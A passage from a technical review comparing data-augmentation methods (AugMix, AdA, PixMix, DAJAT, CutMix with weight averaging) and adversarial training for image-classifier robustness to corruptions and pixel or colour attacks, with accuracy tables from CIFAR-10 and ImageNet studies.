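A little optimization helped, but letting the search choose everything left the network less accurate on corrupted images than ordinary training did. This is probably because the search keeps returning to similar, very damaging images, so the network loses the variety that makes AugMix useful. The table reports only clean and average-case accuracy, so it doesn't show which network would best withstand an optimized colour attack.

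In the main experiments, the test closest to an attack tries ten random rotations and shifts on each CIFAR-10 image and keeps the most harmful. Accuracy was 30.3% with ordinary training, 54.3% with AugMix and 63.2% with AugMax. Both augmentations include rotations and shifts, so models trained with them had already seen these kinds of changes. The test doesn't alter colours or use gradients.

### Optimizing the damage to a network

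DeepAugment creates odd colours and textures by randomly damaging a network that processes images. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, search for the most harmful damage instead. Their method is called AdversarialAugment, or AdA. If *c* is the image-processing network, φ its original weights and δ the damage, AdA trains the classifier with

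$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\nu} L\big(\theta,\,c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The limit ν keeps the picture recognisable. At the recommended setting for CIFAR-10, each layer's weights can change by at most 1.5% of their Euclidean norm. A further check reduces the distortion if the image loses too much of its structure.

AdA's images have both local and global colour shifts, so they resemble colour attacks more closely than AugMax's blends do. However, AdA still can't produce every colour change. When Calian and colleagues adjusted its corruptions to imitate the 15 in CIFAR-10-C, two of its image-processing networks reproduced most of them well, but not brightness or snow.

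The main tests cover corruptions and small pixel changes, not colour attacks. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attack combines several strong gradient searches under an L-infinity bound of 2/255. The AdA rows use EDSR, the sharpening network that DeepAugment also uses.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Error on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 29.4% | 0.5% |
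| AugMix | 96.1% | 12.3% | 7.2% |
| DeepAugment | 92.6% | 11.9% | 23.6% |
| AdA | 93.4% | 15.5% | 41.1% |
| AdA and AugMix | 96.2% | 9.4% | 35.1% |
| AdA and DeepAugment | 91.2% | 12.4% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity bound | 86.1% | 23.6% | 78.2% |

AdA's search for damaging alterations gave much better protection than DeepAugment's random ones, although the two methods also differ in the kinds of alteration they make. AdA never changes pixels directly, so its resistance to pixel attacks came from training on another kind of alteration. Calian and colleagues suggest that small changes to the early layers of the image-processing network have much the same effect as small changes to the pixels. If so, the result is weaker evidence of resistance to large recolourings.

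The protection was much weaker on ImageNet. The best version, AdA with DeepAugment, kept 12.8% accuracy at a bound of 1/255 and only 1.2% at 2/255. AdA also needs several gradient steps through a second network for every image, so it loses much of augmentation's speed advantage.

### Adding PixMix to adversarial training

Adversarial training can also keep its usual search over pixel changes but start from augmented images. Kaufmann and colleagues tried this with PixMix on CIFAR-10, using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty is the largest disagreement the search can find between the predictions for an image and for a slightly changed copy. This penalty is like AugMix's consistency loss, except that the changed copy comes from a search.

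The table gives clean accuracy and UA2, the benchmark's average accuracy under attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone (smaller network) | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| Adversarial, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

Adding PixMix to adversarial training improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images, at limits of 4/255 and 8/255. Training at 4/255 with PixMix beat training at 8/255 without it by 7.1 points on clean images and 3.7 points under attack, although increasing robustness usually lowers clean accuracy.

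Better clean accuracy accounts for only part of the gain in UA2. At 4/255, the network without PixMix kept 42% of its clean accuracy under attack, and the one with PixMix kept 49%. At 8/255, the shares were 49% and 54%.

The network in the first row was much smaller than the other four, so comparing it with them doesn't fairly measure what adversarial training adds to PixMix. It was a Wide ResNet with 40 narrow layers and about 2 million weights, while the others had 28 much wider layers and about 36 million weights. Comparisons with and without PixMix at the same limit are fair in this respect because the networks are the same size.

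It is unclear how much of the improvement is against colour attacks, because the published figures for these networks are averages over all eight attacks, including warping and snow. Much of the gain may come from Wood, Gabor and Kaleidoscope, whose overlaid patterns resemble PixMix's fractals.

Other additions to adversarial training did even better. A network trained at 4/255 on 50 million CIFAR-10 images generated by a diffusion model reached a UA2 of 51.5% and a clean accuracy of 92.4%. Meta Noise Generation learns to produce training noise that prepares a network for several kinds of pixel attack at once. It reached a UA2 of 51.1% and a clean accuracy of 88.9%. PixMix is much simpler than either, since it needs only a fixed collection of patterns.

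For larger images, Kaufmann and colleagues tested perceptual adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes. This method limits the attacker by an estimate of how different the original and altered images look to people, rather than by the change in each pixel. Its UA2 was 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for training with an L2 bound, and its clean accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 71.6%. These gains are small for a method designed to cover attacks beyond pixel changes.

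### When augmentation lowers robustness to pixel changes

Earlier experiments had been discouraging. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, added several augmentations to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained and tested against pixel changes of up to 8/255. Some of their networks also used 500,000 extra photographs, taken from another collection and labelled by a separate classifier.

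The colour jitter came from SimCLR and always included turning one image in five grey. At strength 0 it did only that.

| Augmentation added to adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack, extra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only (default) | 84.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| AutoAugment | 86.2% | 50.4% | 56.6% |
| RandAugment | 85.0% | 47.4% | 52.5% |
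| AugMix | 82.1% | 50.1% | 56.6% |
| Default, random greyscale | 84.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% |
| Default, greyscale and jitter at 0.2 | 83.8% | 51.1% | 58.4% |
| Default, greyscale and jitter at 0.5 | 83.4% | 49.5% | 57.2% |

Clean accuracy in the table is for training without the extra photographs. AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix all lowered accuracy under attack, and RandAugment lowered it most. Stronger jitter also tended to lower it. If the jitter strengths follow SimCLR's scale, a strength of 0.5 corresponds to the CIFAR range given earlier, with hue rotations of up to 36 degrees.

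AutoAugment's loss of 0.4 points when training used only CIFAR-10 could be chance, because the results of ten networks trained with the default settings had a standard deviation of 0.23 points. With the extra photographs, both AutoAugment and AugMix lost about 1.8 points, which is less likely to be chance. Gowal and colleagues note that these augmentations had mostly been tuned for ImageNet and might do better with other settings.

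### Averaging the network's weights

A year later, a group including two of the same researchers found that one kind of augmentation did help. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) starts with robust overfitting, a common problem in which, late in adversarial training, accuracy under attack keeps rising on training images but starts to fall on test images.

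CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another, prevented the fall but did not raise the peak. The gain came from combining it with weight averaging. After each training step, the program updates a second, averaged copy of the weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ at 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. Averaging works somewhat like a vote among many versions of the network, and it helps most when the versions are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, three versions from the same run had similar accuracy under attack, but on the 10,000 test images each made about 890 errors that the other two did not. With ordinary crops, the later versions got worse, which made the averaged network worse too.

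Adding CutMix to weight averaging raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 57.5% on the 28-layer Wide ResNet and from 57.2% to 60.1% on the largest network, where clean accuracy also rose by 1.2 points. A smaller ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points under attack but lost 2.5 on clean images.

Small networks may lack the capacity to learn from data augmentation and adversarial training together. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) added CutMix, Mixup or Cutout to adversarial training of a small ResNet-20 in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, and each lowered the network's accuracy under PGD.

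Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that augmentations for adversarial training should preserve fine local detail. CutMix preserves it within each of the image pieces it combines, but Mixup blends two whole images, and it improved accuracy by only 0.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues also found that posterize and invert reduced robustness. This is a bad sign for colour augmentation, since AugMix includes posterize and most recolourings change pixel values throughout the image.

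### Separate normalization for strong augmentation

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, argue that strong colour changes can help after all if the network handles them separately. They start from a known bound on the error when a network learns from one kind of image and faces another:

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{error on augmented images} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{distance between the two kinds}) + \lambda$$

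Here λ is the lowest combined error one network can achieve on both kinds. Augmentation can lower the first term by reducing overfitting, but it raises the second. They argue that adversarial training makes this worse because attacks work on pixel values, which strong augmentation changes a lot even when the object looks the same.

DAJAT trains on a cropped and flipped version of each image together with one or more strongly augmented versions. The simply and strongly augmented images have separate batch normalization but share all other weights. A consistency loss encourages the same prediction for all versions of an image. After training, the network uses only the normalization for simply augmented images, since those are closest to the images it will be used on.

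With three AutoAugment versions per image and separate normalization layers, accuracy under attack was 51.8%. It fell to 43.6% when all the images shared one set of layers, and to 4.2% when the researchers also removed the consistency loss.

The next table compares using an augmentation in the usual way with using two augmented versions inside DAJAT. The network is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the attack again changes pixels by up to 8/255.

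| Augmentation | Usual way, under attack | DAJAT, under attack | DAJAT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 50.0% | 51.1% | 83.6% |
| Colour jitter | 48.8% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| AugMix | 48.8% | 50.5% | 85.2% |
| AutoAugment | 48.1% | 51.7% | 86.0% |
| RandAugment | 44.7% | 51.3% | 85.5% |

DAJAT removed the harm that strong augmentation did in the usual set-up. Compared with the first row, where DAJAT uses only crops and flips, which is the fairest comparison, colour jitter raised accuracy under attack by 0.5 points and AugMix lowered it by 0.6. Differences this small mean little, because the paper reports both 49.9% and 51.3% for what appears to be the same crops-only set-up with one extra version.

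Clean accuracy improves more clearly, by 1.2 points with colour jitter and 2.4 with AutoAugment. Strong augmentation in DAJAT thus mainly reduces the loss of accuracy on ordinary images caused by adversarial training, without making models much more robust to pixel attacks.

### Why the results differ

PixMix's gains do not contradict the losses that Gowal and colleagues found. They tested with the same kind of pixel change used in training, so training on unusual colours and textures could easily have lowered accuracy. UA2 instead measures accuracy under attacks not used in training, where more varied training is more likely to help. Gowal and colleagues also did not test PixMix, and the published comparison of PixMix with adversarial training does not report accuracy under pixel attacks.

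An augmentation that reduces a network's error on corrupted images can also make the same network more vulnerable to attack. Adding AugMix to AdA cut the error on corrupted images from 15.5% to 9.4% but lowered accuracy under pixel attack from 41.1% to 35.1%.

None of these comparisons includes a separate score for an optimized recolouring. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* reports that a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against ReColorAdv had 45.8% accuracy under that attack and 88.7% on clean images. An undefended network had 3.0% accuracy under the same attack, so training directly against a colour attack can help far more than any augmentation has been shown to.

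Even that protection depends on the attacker using only recolouring. When Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with other attacks, they reduced the accuracy of a network trained with TRADES to 5.7%. PixMix's best results also rely on TRADES. A combined attack would be a much harder test than UA2, which applies its attacks one at a time.
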